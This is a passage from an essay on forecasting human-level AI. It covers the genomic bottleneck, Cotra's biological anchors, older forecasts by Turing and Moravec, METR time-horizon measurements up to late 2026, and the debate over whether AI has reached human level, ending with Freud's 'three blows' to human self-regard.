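A complete wiring list would therefore be about 600,000 times too large for the genome. Zador calls this mismatch the genomic bottleneck and puts it at at least six orders of magnitude, slightly more than these figures imply. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024), which Zador also worked on, gives a range of five to six.

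The true shortfall is probably larger, because the genome also has to specify the liver and the skeleton, and much of it may do nothing useful. Raj (2012), in *Evolution and the structure of learning agents*, cites estimates of 200 to 800 million useful bits, or 25 to 100 megabytes. Genome size is also a poor predictor of intelligence. A mouse's genome is about as large as a person's, and the marbled lungfish's is more than 40 times larger.

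A genome can hold enough information to specify every connection in a very small brain. A table of every possible connection between the nematode's 302 neurons needs only about 91,000 bits (302²), and its genome holds roughly 200 million bits. The worm's wiring is in fact nearly the same in every individual.

### Rules for wiring a brain

Zador concludes that the human genome must hold compressed rules for wiring a brain. A rule as short as "connect to your four nearest neighbours" can wire up a grid of any size. Real neurons use more complex rules, such as growing towards cells that carry particular molecules on their surface. Much of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, also seems to repeat one basic circuit many times.

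He argues that such rules give animals most of their behaviour ready-made. Spiders hunt as soon as they hatch, and a colt can walk within hours. Deer mice are a better test because researchers have separated inheritance from upbringing. Closely related species dig burrows of different lengths and shapes, and pups raised by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents.

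Evolution would favour animals that are born with most of their adult abilities. Suppose two species are equally capable as adults, but one performs at 98% of its adult level from birth, while the other starts at 50% and needs a month of practice to catch up. More of the second species' young will die in that month. Learning is worth the delay when the environment changes faster than genes can. A fruit-eating animal might inherit a tendency to look for trees, but each individual has to learn where the local ones are.

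Inheritance and learning often work together. Rats have brain cells that become active when the animal is in a particular place, and these cells start to map space the first time a pup explores outside its nest. The ability to make maps is inborn, but the rat has to learn each map. Monkeys that have never seen a face prefer faces to other things the first time they see any, though they still have to learn to tell individuals apart.

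Zador's examples, such as a colt that walks on its first day, are much stronger evidence about animals than about people. We can infer little from them about how a teenager learns algebra, for instance. Zador acknowledges that humans are an outlier and may spend longer learning than any other animal.

### The case for a general learner

Other researchers think the brain is mainly a general learner and that genes supply the learning method. LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks, have suggested that children rely mostly on a powerful way of finding patterns in experience that nobody has labelled. *Evolving Decomposed Plasticity Rules for Information-Bottlenecked Meta-Learning* (2021) applies a similar idea to machines by evolving a compact set of rules for how connections change with experience, rather than the connections themselves.

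The uniformity of the cortex supports this view. Zador himself notes that the areas for vision and hearing have similar wiring. In 2000, von Melchner, Pallas and Sur reported that they had rerouted nerves from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles sound. The grown ferrets responded to lights processed there as things they saw, although this vision was blurrier than normal. The same tissue can evidently learn to process either sense, at least roughly. People also learn to read, drive and program, none of which has existed long enough for genes to adapt to it.

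Both sides appeal to the genomic bottleneck. *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* (2024) argues that because heredity can't fully specify a nervous system, learning has to supply the rest. But a short rule can also fill in billions of connections without any learning, as the grid shows. The bottleneck means the genome can't list every connection, but it is consistent with both views.

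Comparing the genome with the amount of information a child takes in doesn't settle the question either, because the result depends on which rate is used. People act at about 10 bits a second, and at that rate twenty years of waking life come to about 500 megabytes, slightly less than the genome. If the rate at which the eyes send signals is used instead, the total is about a million times the size of the genome.

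The disagreement is smaller than it sounds. The "no free lunch" theorem implies that no method can learn well from every possible kind of data, so even a very general learner must inherit some assumptions about the world. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) takes the middle position that the genome holds both prior knowledge and the mechanisms of learning. This is the most plausible view, though how much of each a human child inherits is an open question.

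### An artificial genome

Shuvaev and colleagues tested whether a small genome could transmit an ability. They trained a network with about 600,000 connections to recognise handwritten digits. A second network, with about 2,000 parameters, acted as its genome. Each neuron in the large network had a string of binary tags, like the molecules on a real cell, and the small network used the tags of two neurons to set the strength of the connection between them. The researchers trained the large network briefly, fitted the small one to its connections, rebuilt the large one from the small one, and repeated the cycle.

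The rebuilt network recognised 94% of digits before it had any training of its own, compared with 10% for guessing and about 98% after full training. A description 322 times smaller than the network therefore preserved nearly all of its ability, but fitting the brain's wiring into the human genome would require about 2,000 times more compression than that.

The artificial genome helped much less with learning. On photographs of objects such as cars and cats, a network rebuilt from a genome started at 76%, but it then improved no faster than an ordinary network that had reached the same score by training. A network whose genome came from the digits learned to recognise clothes more slowly than one that started from random connections. Transferring only the first two layers of the photograph network, which detect simple features that many images share, did help with reading house numbers.

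The results support Zador's claim that compact rules can encode a ready-made skill. They are only weak evidence against the idea that genes supply a learning method, because the artificial genome set each network's starting connections but could not change the training procedure, which was the same for every network. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) extends the approach to a network that adds modules as it learns harder tasks. Wiring from the artificial genome stayed simple in every module, while directly trained wiring became more complex in the newest modules.

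### The genome anchor

Cotra used the genome's size for another of her estimates of the computation needed for transformative AI. Her genome anchor assumes that the model would have as many parameters as the genome has bytes, 7.5 × 10⁸, and would run at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, ten times her central figure for the brain. Training would search for a compact recipe for a large brain, as evolution did. Evolution judges a genome over a generation, so she assumed that finding out whether a change helped would take about five years of the model's experience. One such trial for each parameter would need

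7.5 × 10⁸ trials × 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s ≈ 10³³ FLOP

Her fuller calculation gives a median of about 3 × 10³³, far less than her evolution anchor of 10⁴¹. Epoch AI's *grokking bioanchors* explains that this is mainly because she assumes engineers can search much more efficiently than natural selection.

Cotra was sceptical of this anchor and gave it a weight of 10%. Nobody knew how to design a network in which so few parameters control so much computation. She also pointed out that mice have genomes as large as ours. By the same reasoning, training a model with a fraction of a mouse's brainpower to pick up new video games quickly would have cost only about $2.25 million in 2020, but researchers had tried and failed to build such models.

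### Twenty-five years or 10¹⁷

Raj tried to calculate how much time inherited information saves. He imagined an agent, a program that controls a body, that can learn in 25 years what an average person learns in that time. To do so, it has to start with C bits of the right information. He assumed that an agent without those bits could get them only by evolution, which would add R correct bits in each generation by testing all 2ᴿ combinations and keeping the best.

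Evolution then needs C/R generations. Raj assumed that the time needed to test an agent rises steadily from almost nothing to 25 years as its abilities grow, so the average test takes half of that. The total is

½ × 2ᴿ × (C/R) × 25 years

He took C as 400 million bits, based on estimates of the useful information in the human genome, and R as 30. That gives about 13 million generations of about a billion agents each, for a total of 1.7 × 10¹⁷ agent-years (one agent-year is one agent living for one year). If a billion agents live at once, evolution takes 170 million years.

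The answer depends almost entirely on R. Doubling C only doubles the total, but adding ten to R multiplies it by about 700.

| R, bits found per generation | Total agent-years | Time with a billion agents at once |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 × 10¹¹ | 500 million years |
| 20 | 2.6 × 10¹⁴ | 250 million years |
| 30 (Raj's choice) | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | 170 million years |
| 40 | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 140 billion years |

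The first two rows need far fewer agent-years than Raj's case but take longer, because they need more generations and most of the billion agents have nothing to test. Raj chose 30 because 2³⁰ is about a billion, the number of agents he had assumed. He had no biological measurement of R, so 10¹⁷ is not an estimate of what evolution needed. He also assumed that a better combination is always within reach, and left out sexual reproduction, which lets a population combine useful changes from different individuals.

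He argued that AI systems couldn't rapidly design ever more capable successors, and his most important assumption was that only blind trial can supply the missing bits. But engineers don't search blindly, and an ordinary training run calculates how to change each parameter to reduce the model's errors. The example still shows how an individual can learn quickly by using information that took its ancestors an enormous effort to find.

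### What people inherit from other people

People inherit culture as well as genes. People with brains as large as ours lived about 300,000 years ago, and the brain had reached its modern shape by about 35,000 years ago. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, and modern science about 400. Children whose ancestors never wrote learn to read as readily as anyone else, so the ability to learn to read must be much older than writing.

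Some of what a typical adult can do today is therefore accumulated knowledge, even when it feels like raw intelligence. Frank, Everett and colleagues (2008) studied the Pirahã, an Amazonian people whose language has no words for exact numbers. Pirahã adults could lay out one balloon for each spool of thread in front of them, but made mistakes when they had to remember how many spools there had been. Counting words are an invention that helps people keep track of exact quantities. Scores on intelligence tests also rose by about three points a decade in many countries during the twentieth century, much too fast for genetic change to explain.

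Genes may matter here by making people good at learning from each other. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) gave the same set of tests to 105 two-year-old children and 106 chimpanzees. The two groups did about equally well on problems about space, quantity and cause, but the children were far better at tasks such as copying a solution someone had shown them. A species with this talent can pass on discoveries without genetic change.

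A language model inherits much of this culture through the text it learns from. Cotra calculated that GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, trained on as much text as a person could read in about a hundred lifetimes. At the same rate, the 36 trillion tokens used to train Qwen3 would take about 12,000 lifetimes to read. Text leaves out a lot, including most of what people teach by demonstration, such as how to knead dough. But it includes the results of thousands of years of work in mathematics, law and medicine, so the model doesn't have to rediscover them.

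This helps explain why AI has developed in an order that Zador didn't expect. In 2019 he thought that matching a mouse was the hard part and that human intelligence might be only a small step further, since human brains seem to use no fundamentally new biological principles. Language models later wrote essays and proved theorems before any robot could move through a forest like a squirrel. The models learned these skills from human culture, without first acquiring the animal abilities that people needed to build that culture.

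### Whether a training run is like evolution or a lifetime

The evolution and lifetime anchors each compare a training run with a biological process. The main points of comparison are these:

| | Evolution | A lifetime | A training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Genomes in a population | Synapses in one brain | Parameters in one model |
| What guides the change | Numbers of surviving offspring | Experience and teaching | Prediction errors and rewards |
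| Starting point | The first living things | A newborn's brain | Usually random parameters in a network that people designed |
| What successors can receive | A genome of about 750 megabytes | Whatever others learn from the person | An exact copy of every parameter |

*Rethinking supervised learning* (2020) suggests that training a network from scratch may be more like simulating evolution than like an adult learning a new concept. Zador similarly argues that because a network starts with random connections, its training has to supply both what an animal inherits and what it learns. He suggests that "supervised evolution" would be about as accurate a name as "supervised learning".

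The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy gave a more recent version in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025), an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He called pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, "crappy evolution" because it gives the model knowledge and ability that later training can build on. Patel objected that evolution has to pass everything through a small genome, so it hands down a way of learning rather than knowledge. A model's parameters are more like a finished brain. The 70 billion parameters of a large Llama model take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, nearly 200 times as much as the human genome.

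Karpathy granted much of this, but replied that pretraining both fills the model with facts and builds circuits for learning from the text in front of it, as when a model picks up a task from a few examples. Patel had suggested that pretraining might resemble evolution in this respect, with learning during a conversation corresponding to learning during a lifetime. *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers* (2025) offers some support. In its experiments, stable conditions favoured storing answers in the parameters, while reliable cues in the input favoured working them out afresh, much as stable environments favour instinct and reliable cues favour flexible behaviour in animals. The paper claims only that the two systems respond to similar pressures, not that they work in the same way.

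The main reason to compare training to a lifetime is that a single model gradually changes in response to its own errors, with no population, reproduction or death. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore classes a training run as the development of one individual and places evolution among models, over decades of AI research. Companies copy successful models, modify them and abandon others, and designs spread between laboratories.

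*A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) also describes models that progress from simple to complex language in roughly the order that children do. But *No Such Thing as a General Learner* (2024) warns that different ways of learning can lead to the same behaviour. Simple sentences may come first for any learner because they are common and complex ones build on them. The same paper adds that if models need extra text to make up for what humans inherit through evolution, they may represent generations of humans better than one person.

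Children and language models also learn material in a different order. *The Philosophical Foundations of Growing AI Like A Child* (2025) notes that children start with limited abilities and build abstract ideas on a basic understanding of objects and people. A language model is trained on both tax law and nursery rhymes from the start, and may be able to discuss gravity without any physical experience of it. Karpathy says that imitating human documents produces "ghosts" rather than animals.

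A training run therefore works more like learning than like natural selection, but it has to supply much of what a newborn inherits, and it draws on more text than any child could read. It might need more computation than a lifetime because it starts without that inheritance. It should need far less than evolution because people have already designed the network and written the text, and because the training algorithm can calculate which changes will reduce the network's errors. Neither comparison is close enough to show where between the lifetime and evolution anchors the computation for human-level AI would fall, or even that it must fall between them.

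## How long engineers have needed, and how the biological estimates have fared

Researchers have been predicting when machines will match people for about as long as they have been trying to build such machines. The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) proposed the imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and must decide which is which. He expected that in about fifty years, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of choosing correctly after five minutes. This is a much lower standard than human-level intelligence, but he also hoped machines would eventually compete with people "in all purely intellectual fields".

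He thought the hard part would be writing the program. Estimates of the brain's storage ranged from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ binary digits. Turing favoured the lower figures, believed that higher thinking used only a small fraction of the total, and guessed that 10⁹ digits would be enough for the game. He could write about a thousand digits of program a day, so he calculated that sixty people might do the job in fifty years:

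60 people × 50 years × 365 days × 1,000 digits ≈ 1.1 × 10⁹ digits

That allows for no days off and no mistakes, and Turing remarked that "some more expeditious method seems desirable".

### The child machine

His faster method was to write a program that imitated a child's mind and then teach it. He compared a child's brain to a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets, so he hoped the program would be short. He assumed that educating the machine would take about as much work as educating a child.

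Turing thought the first design would probably fail, so experimenters would have to teach one machine, see how well it learned, and try another. He likened this to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. He expected the process to be faster than evolution, because someone who finds the cause of a weakness can often think of a change that would fix it. He also saw that the teacher would need a language as well as rewards and punishments, since each reward or punishment gives the pupil very little information.

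Engineers eventually did something similar. They wrote a fairly short program that adjusts a language model's parameters, rather than writing the model itself line by line. The model learns most of what it knows from text, and rewards then refine its behaviour. But this education took the equivalent of thousands of lifetimes of reading, far more than a child needs or Turing assumed.

Machines met Turing's standard about 25 years later than he predicted. Johnson, who writes for the University of California, San Diego, reports that in a 2025 test there, interrogators took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, so they chose correctly only 27% of the time. The researchers had told the model to play a particular character. Without that instruction, it fooled interrogators 36% of the time, which still satisfies Turing's prediction.

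Turing's hardware estimates were much less accurate. Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama model also passed his test, and at 16 bits per parameter it needs about 6,500 times as much storage as he allowed. He also thought computers were probably fast enough already. The Manchester computer he used did fewer than a thousand operations a second, and at that speed, training this Llama model would have taken over a million billion years.

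### Moravec's dates

Moravec based his forecast on hardware. In *Mind Children* (1988) he estimated how much computation the retina does and scaled that up to the whole brain, which gave about 10¹³ calculations a second. He then extended the trend in computer prices and concluded that a supercomputer would reach this speed by about 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by about 2030. Ten years later he raised the requirement to 10¹⁴ and expected cheap machines to meet it in the 2020s.

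Computers reached 10¹³ FLOP/s, the speed Moravec estimated was needed to run a mind, earlier than predicted. Japan's Earth Simulator passed it in 2002, and by 2017 a graphics card that cost about $700 could match it. Human-level intelligence did not follow. The speed needed to run a mind is little help in estimating the computation needed to produce one. At 10¹³ FLOP/s, training GPT-4 would have taken about 67,000 years.

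### Cotra's forecast

Cotra's 2020 report avoided this mistake by estimating the computation needed for training. Besides using the lifetime, genome and evolution anchors, she gave 65% of the weight to three neural network anchors. In these, she assumed a model that does about as much computation per second as a brain and has as many parameters as networks of that power usually have. The estimate then depends on how much experience the model needs.

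According to Epoch AI, Cotra considered this her largest source of uncertainty. It depends on what she called the effective horizon length, roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback almost at once, while one learning to run a business might not get feedback on a decision for months. Her short horizon runs from one second of experience to about 17 minutes, her medium horizon up to 12 days, and her long horizon up to 32 years.

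She then estimated when a developer could afford each amount. She assumed that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years, and that better algorithms would halve the amount needed every two to three years. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, until it reached 1% of the largest economy's annual output. These assumptions gave an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. Her median estimate was 2050.

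### The anchors against the record

In 2022 Google trained a language model called PaLM with about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than the roughly 10²⁴ FLOP that a brain does while a person grows up. PaLM could explain jokes and write simple programs, but it was far less capable than a competent adult at most tasks. So a lifetime of computation was not enough with the methods of 2022. This result doesn't contradict Cotra's own lifetime anchor, because she had raised it to 10²⁸ FLOP to allow for inefficiency, and PaLM used only 1/4,000 of that.

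xAI used an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4, which it released in 2025. This is one of the largest published estimates for any training run, but it is still about fourteen orders of magnitude below the evolution anchor. Companies rarely publish figures for newer models, some of which have probably used more.

From 2010 to 2024, the computation in the largest training runs grew four- to fivefold a year. If it kept growing fivefold, closing the gap to the evolution anchor would take

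log(10⁴¹ / 5 × 10²⁶) / log 5 ≈ 20 years

which means about 2045. The table gives the same calculation for all six anchors, using the medians in Epoch AI's summary, and for a slower growth rate of 3.6 times a year.

| Anchor | Median, FLOP | Cotra's weight | Years from Grok 4 at 5× a year | Years at 3.6× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% | 2 | 2 |
| Short horizon | 10³² | 15% | 8 | 10 |
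| Genome | 10³³ | 10% | 9 | 11 |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 11 | 14 |
| Long horizon | 10³⁷ | 20% | 15 | 19 |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 20 | 26 |

Fivefold annual growth can't last that long. If a run of Grok 4's size costs $500 million and prices fall as Cotra assumed, a run that matched the evolution anchor in 2045 would cost about $3 × 10²⁰, roughly three million times what the world economy produces in a year. If companies stopped at Cotra's limit of 1% of the largest economy, now about $300 billion, fivefold growth could continue for only about five years. Runs would then use around 10³⁰ FLOP, which is past her lifetime anchor but well short of the other five. After that, runs could grow only as fast as prices fell or the economy expanded, though better algorithms could make each operation accomplish more.

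### What Cotra got right and wrong

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander reviewed Cotra's forecast and thought she had got most of the difficult parts right. Progress since 2020 has come largely from more computation, as she expected, though better algorithms also turned out to matter a great deal. Progress has also been fairly smooth, and her estimates of spending and prices were close.

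Her large error was in algorithmic progress. She expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, but according to the figures Alexander uses, their efficiency tripled each year. Computation grew 3.6-fold a year, so the two together improved training about 10.7-fold a year, while she had expected a combined improvement of about 3.6-fold. Over five years, training improves by a factor of 140,000 at the actual rate, compared with 600 at the rate she expected.

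Cotra had relied mainly on a study of image-classification programs, which found that the computation needed to match an older program halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can't directly optimise for a task that no system can yet do. She also wrote that she had spent the least time on this part of the model. Alexander explains that the measured pace varies about tenfold between tasks and is faster on hard tasks, where researchers haven't yet found the easy improvements.

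In 2023 Tom Davidson published a version of the model in which AI helps speed up AI research. Its median was 2043, but this moved to 2030 when John Crox put in more recent data in 2025. A rough calculation with Cotra's own anchors gives a similar date. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year from 2020 to 2025, Grok 4's training was equivalent to about 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. If training compute, adjusted for efficiency in this way, grew 10.7-fold a year, training runs would reach the medium-horizon anchor about five years later.

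The same calculation puts Grok 4 past Cotra's lifetime anchor, even with her allowance for inefficiency. Grok 4 did not transform the world, which is evidence against that anchor.

Alexander is impressed that correcting one or two numbers brings the model into line with what informed people now expect. But those people could be wrong too, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the arrival of human-level AI would be. No one has yet tested the biological part of the forecast above the lifetime anchor. It is already easier to accept Marius Hobbhahn's criticism that the model was overconfident because it treated quantities such as algorithmic progress as single fixed values. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely.

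### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, rejected biological estimates altogether in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He noted that a brain uses about 20 watts, and that nobody would predict human-level AI for the year when computers first used that much power. He thought equating an AI's computation with the brain's was no better, because the two use their resources in entirely different ways. He argued that how much computation an AI needs depends on what its designers know, and that when they will learn it can't be predicted from biology. Similarly, no amount of money would have bought an aeroplane in 1900, because nobody knew how to build one. He also expected new methods to make the calculations irrelevant.

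Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run Open Philanthropy, had already argued that the anchors were meant to bound the date rather than pinpoint it. If training one enormous model would work by a certain year, a cleverer method could only bring the date forward. This is a good defence of using the anchors as a soft upper limit, but a weaker one of a median of 2050, which readers naturally took as a prediction.

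Alexander replies that the new methods haven't appeared. Systems have improved mainly through larger versions of existing methods, and the main surprise was the gain from letting models compute for longer before they answer. But Yudkowsky had also reasoned that if existing methods were going to take until the 2050s, researchers would find better ones first. He expected human-level AI before 2050 in either case, and most forecasters have since moved their estimates closer to his.

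The comparison with watts is unfair in one respect, because more computation has improved AI models quite predictably for over a decade, while more power doesn't make a computer more intelligent. So it was reasonable to expect that enough computation would produce human-level AI. Yudkowsky's objection is much stronger against the claim that the amount needed can be estimated from biology, because the anchors differ by thirteen orders of magnitude.

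### What AI could do by late 2026

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, gives models software tasks and records how long human experts take to do them. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. The model may need only minutes to do the same task. Cotra's effective horizon length is a different quantity, which concerns how long feedback takes during training.

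In January 2026 the best model METR had measured, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. In February METR estimated 12 hours for Opus 4.6. By March Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, thought her forecast was much too low and guessed that the figure would pass 100 hours.

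METR published new measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The result falls between Cotra's two predictions. If the trend continued, the horizon would reach a year of work, about 2,000 hours, in mid-2028.

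These figures are imprecise. The range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because METR had only 19 tasks that took people longer than eight hours and had often guessed the human times. Equal multiples of time also don't represent equal increases in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

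Once AI systems' horizon reaches weeks, it may also understate the length of the projects they could complete. Cotra points out that people can't usefully divide the job of fixing one small bug, but they do divide year-long projects. If AI systems could reliably do two-week tasks, some could act as managers and split up projects of any length for others. She doubts that this would fully work, because dividing a project well requires understanding the whole.

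The tasks are also tidier than most jobs. Faisal reports that the same models still do worse than people at work that calls for judgement and has no answer a program can check. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam examined data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. He found that AI manages much shorter tasks in real research than METR's results suggest, and that the gap at OpenAI widened between June and October.

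AI is now speeding up the engineers who build it, which makes extrapolation even harder. METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic and concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times, along with its very uncertain estimate that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so outsiders can't check the conclusion properly. Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation leaves less than a year until AI can fully drive its own improvement. METR saw no obstacle that would stop progress over the next twelve months, but had little confidence in that finding.

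On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with Claude. The hypothesis concerns the distribution of prime numbers and had been open since 1859. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two groups of specialists in computer-checked mathematics certified the proof within a day. Alpöge chose the general approach, but Claude then made advances that went beyond his grasp of some of the mathematics, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

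When Musk announced that superintelligence had arrived, LeCun replied that a 17-year-old learns to drive in about 20 hours of practice, while no car can yet drive itself everywhere. He added that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) quotes a reader's retort that the teenager had already trained for 17 years. That is a fair point about how fast people learn, and one could add everything the teenager inherited, but the teenager can still drive almost anywhere.

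### Whether AI has reached human level

In February 2026 *Nature* published Chen, Belkin and colleagues' *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, which answers yes. The four authors, who work in philosophy, linguistics and computer science, use a common definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can do. They argue that people demand more of machines than of each other. No one knows everything or avoids all mistakes, and we judge other people intelligent from what they say and do, without examining their brains.

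Johnson describes the three levels of evidence the authors use. A system reaches the first by holding an adequate conversation, and the second by performing like an expert, with gold medals in student olympiads and doctoral-level work in several fields. The third requires revolutionary discoveries, which few people ever make. The authors held that the best language models had reached the first two levels, and that this is more than we ask of any person.

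Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their answers to several objections, along with philosophers' criticisms. To the objection that AI has no body, they replied that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not make him less intelligent. To the objection that models need far more data than children, they replied that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is as good as one who reached it in a year.

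The chess example holds for skills a learner has already acquired, but learning quickly is itself an ability, and most jobs require it. A master who needed ten years to learn each new game would be a poor choice for a job that involved playing a different one every week. The philosopher Daniel Story noticed another problem. Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, then dismiss the requirement to perform physical tasks as human-centred.

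Tim Maudlin, another philosopher, objected to judging intelligence by behaviour alone. He imagined a table that lists a sensible reply to every possible conversation. A machine that only looked up replies would behave perfectly, but nobody would call it intelligent. Such a table could never exist, because conversations of just 1,000 characters, with 30 symbols to choose from, would need about 10¹⁴⁷⁷ entries. Maudlin used it to argue that behaviour is evidence of intelligence only in combination with what we know about how a system produces it. His objection matters a great deal to whether a machine thinks, but less to what it can do, which is what "human-level" measures.

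Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that tests measure performance on familiar kinds of tasks, while general intelligence requires reliable performance on unfamiliar ones. They cite an experiment in which people and language models rated news sources. The ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin, people tended to withhold judgement while the models answered confidently. This difference would matter in any job where a wrong answer does more harm than no answer.

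Some of their other evidence quickly became outdated. They wrote that language models struggle with long tasks and discounted proofs of open problems as recombinations of known techniques in sometimes obscure areas, but the Riemann hypothesis is a well-known problem. GPT-6 Astra has also done well in unfamiliar settings. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports its scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles whose rules a player has to discover. It scored 62.7% with standard software around the model, and 99.9% with software that preserved its earlier reasoning between moves.

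Judged against a typical competent adult, AI had probably not reached human level by late 2026. It was still weak in areas such as learning continuously from experience, remembering what happened weeks earlier and judging messy situations. Almost every adult can start a new job and be noticeably better at it a month later, even though Chen and colleagues are right that no person can do everything. Their conclusion that AI has reached human level is reasonable if the definition counts only breadth of knowledge and expert problem-solving.

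### Current forecasts

Forecasts of human-level AI now range from "already here" to the next century, partly because they describe different events. After the release of GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought so too. AGI Society points out that neither defined the term.

Hassabis has shortened his forecast quickly. In December 2025 he thought AGI could be five to ten years away, and by May 2026 he suggested about 2030. He then moved to 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). Progress with agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, is part of the reason. He has acknowledged that some of his urgent language was meant to make governments and the public take the technology seriously.

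In 2025, Karpathy estimated that human-level AI was about a decade away. He used an older OpenAI definition, under which the system must be able to do any economically valuable task at least as well as people.

In the largest survey of AI researchers, Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 people in 2023 who had published in leading AI venues. Their combined answers gave even odds that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. When the question was instead when machines could fully automate every occupation, the even-odds date was 2116. The two events are nearly the same, since an occupation consists of tasks, so the wording alone moved the answer by 69 years.

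| Forecast | Date | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and Brockman, 2026 | already here | AGI, with no definition |
| Hassabis, 2026 | 2028 or 2029 | AI that can do almost any cognitive task people can |
| Davidson's model with Crox's data, 2025 | 2030 | AI that can do all cognitive tasks |
| Karpathy, 2025 | about 2035 | AI that does any economically valuable task as well as people |
| Survey by Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 2047 | machines do every task better and more cheaply than workers |
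| Same survey, different question | 2116 | machines can fully automate every occupation |
| Cotra, 2020 | 2050 | AI with at least the impact of the Industrial Revolution |

Several of these events require more than a typical adult can do, so human-level AI should come somewhat earlier than those dates. The older forecasts also predate most of the recent progress, and by 2022 Cotra had moved her median to 2040.

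The nearer dates depend on whether current methods can supply the missing abilities. The *Nature* article *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* cites a March 2025 survey in which 76% of leading researchers thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. Hassabis considers continual learning, memory and consistent reasoning unsolved, but he expects researchers to solve them within two or three years.

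## The argument that human-level AI would be a conceptual revolution

Several writers expect that human-level AI would change humanity's self-image as deeply as modern astronomy and biology did. Most of them use the displacement argument, the argument that AI would remove humans from a privileged place, as Copernicus, Darwin and Freud supposedly did.

### Freud's three blows

Sigmund Freud drew up this list in his 1917 essay *Eine Schwierigkeit der Psychoanalyse* (translated into English in 1920 as *One of the Difficulties of Psycho-Analysis*) and put his own work last. He wanted to explain why so many people disliked psychoanalysis, his theory and treatment of mental disorders. He thought the reason was emotional rather than intellectual.

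Freud argued that science had wounded humanity's self-love three times. Copernicus moved the Earth from the centre of the universe, a position people had taken as a sign of their importance. Darwin showed that humans descend from animals. Psychoanalysis then showed that much of mental life is unconscious, so that the ego, the conscious self, "is not master in its own house". Freud considered this third blow the most painful, and was not surprised that people refused to believe in psychoanalysis.

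Later versions of the argument usually leave out two of Freud's qualifications. Aristarchus of Samos said in the third century BC that the Earth moves around the Sun, but Freud thought the idea hurt human pride only when it became generally accepted, many centuries later. By the same reasoning, a human-level machine would hurt nobody's pride until people agreed that it was intelligent. Freud also believed that young children, and peoples who trace their descent to an animal ancestor, see no gulf between humans and animals. If so, the pride that Darwin injured was specific to certain cultures.

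### How AI joined the list

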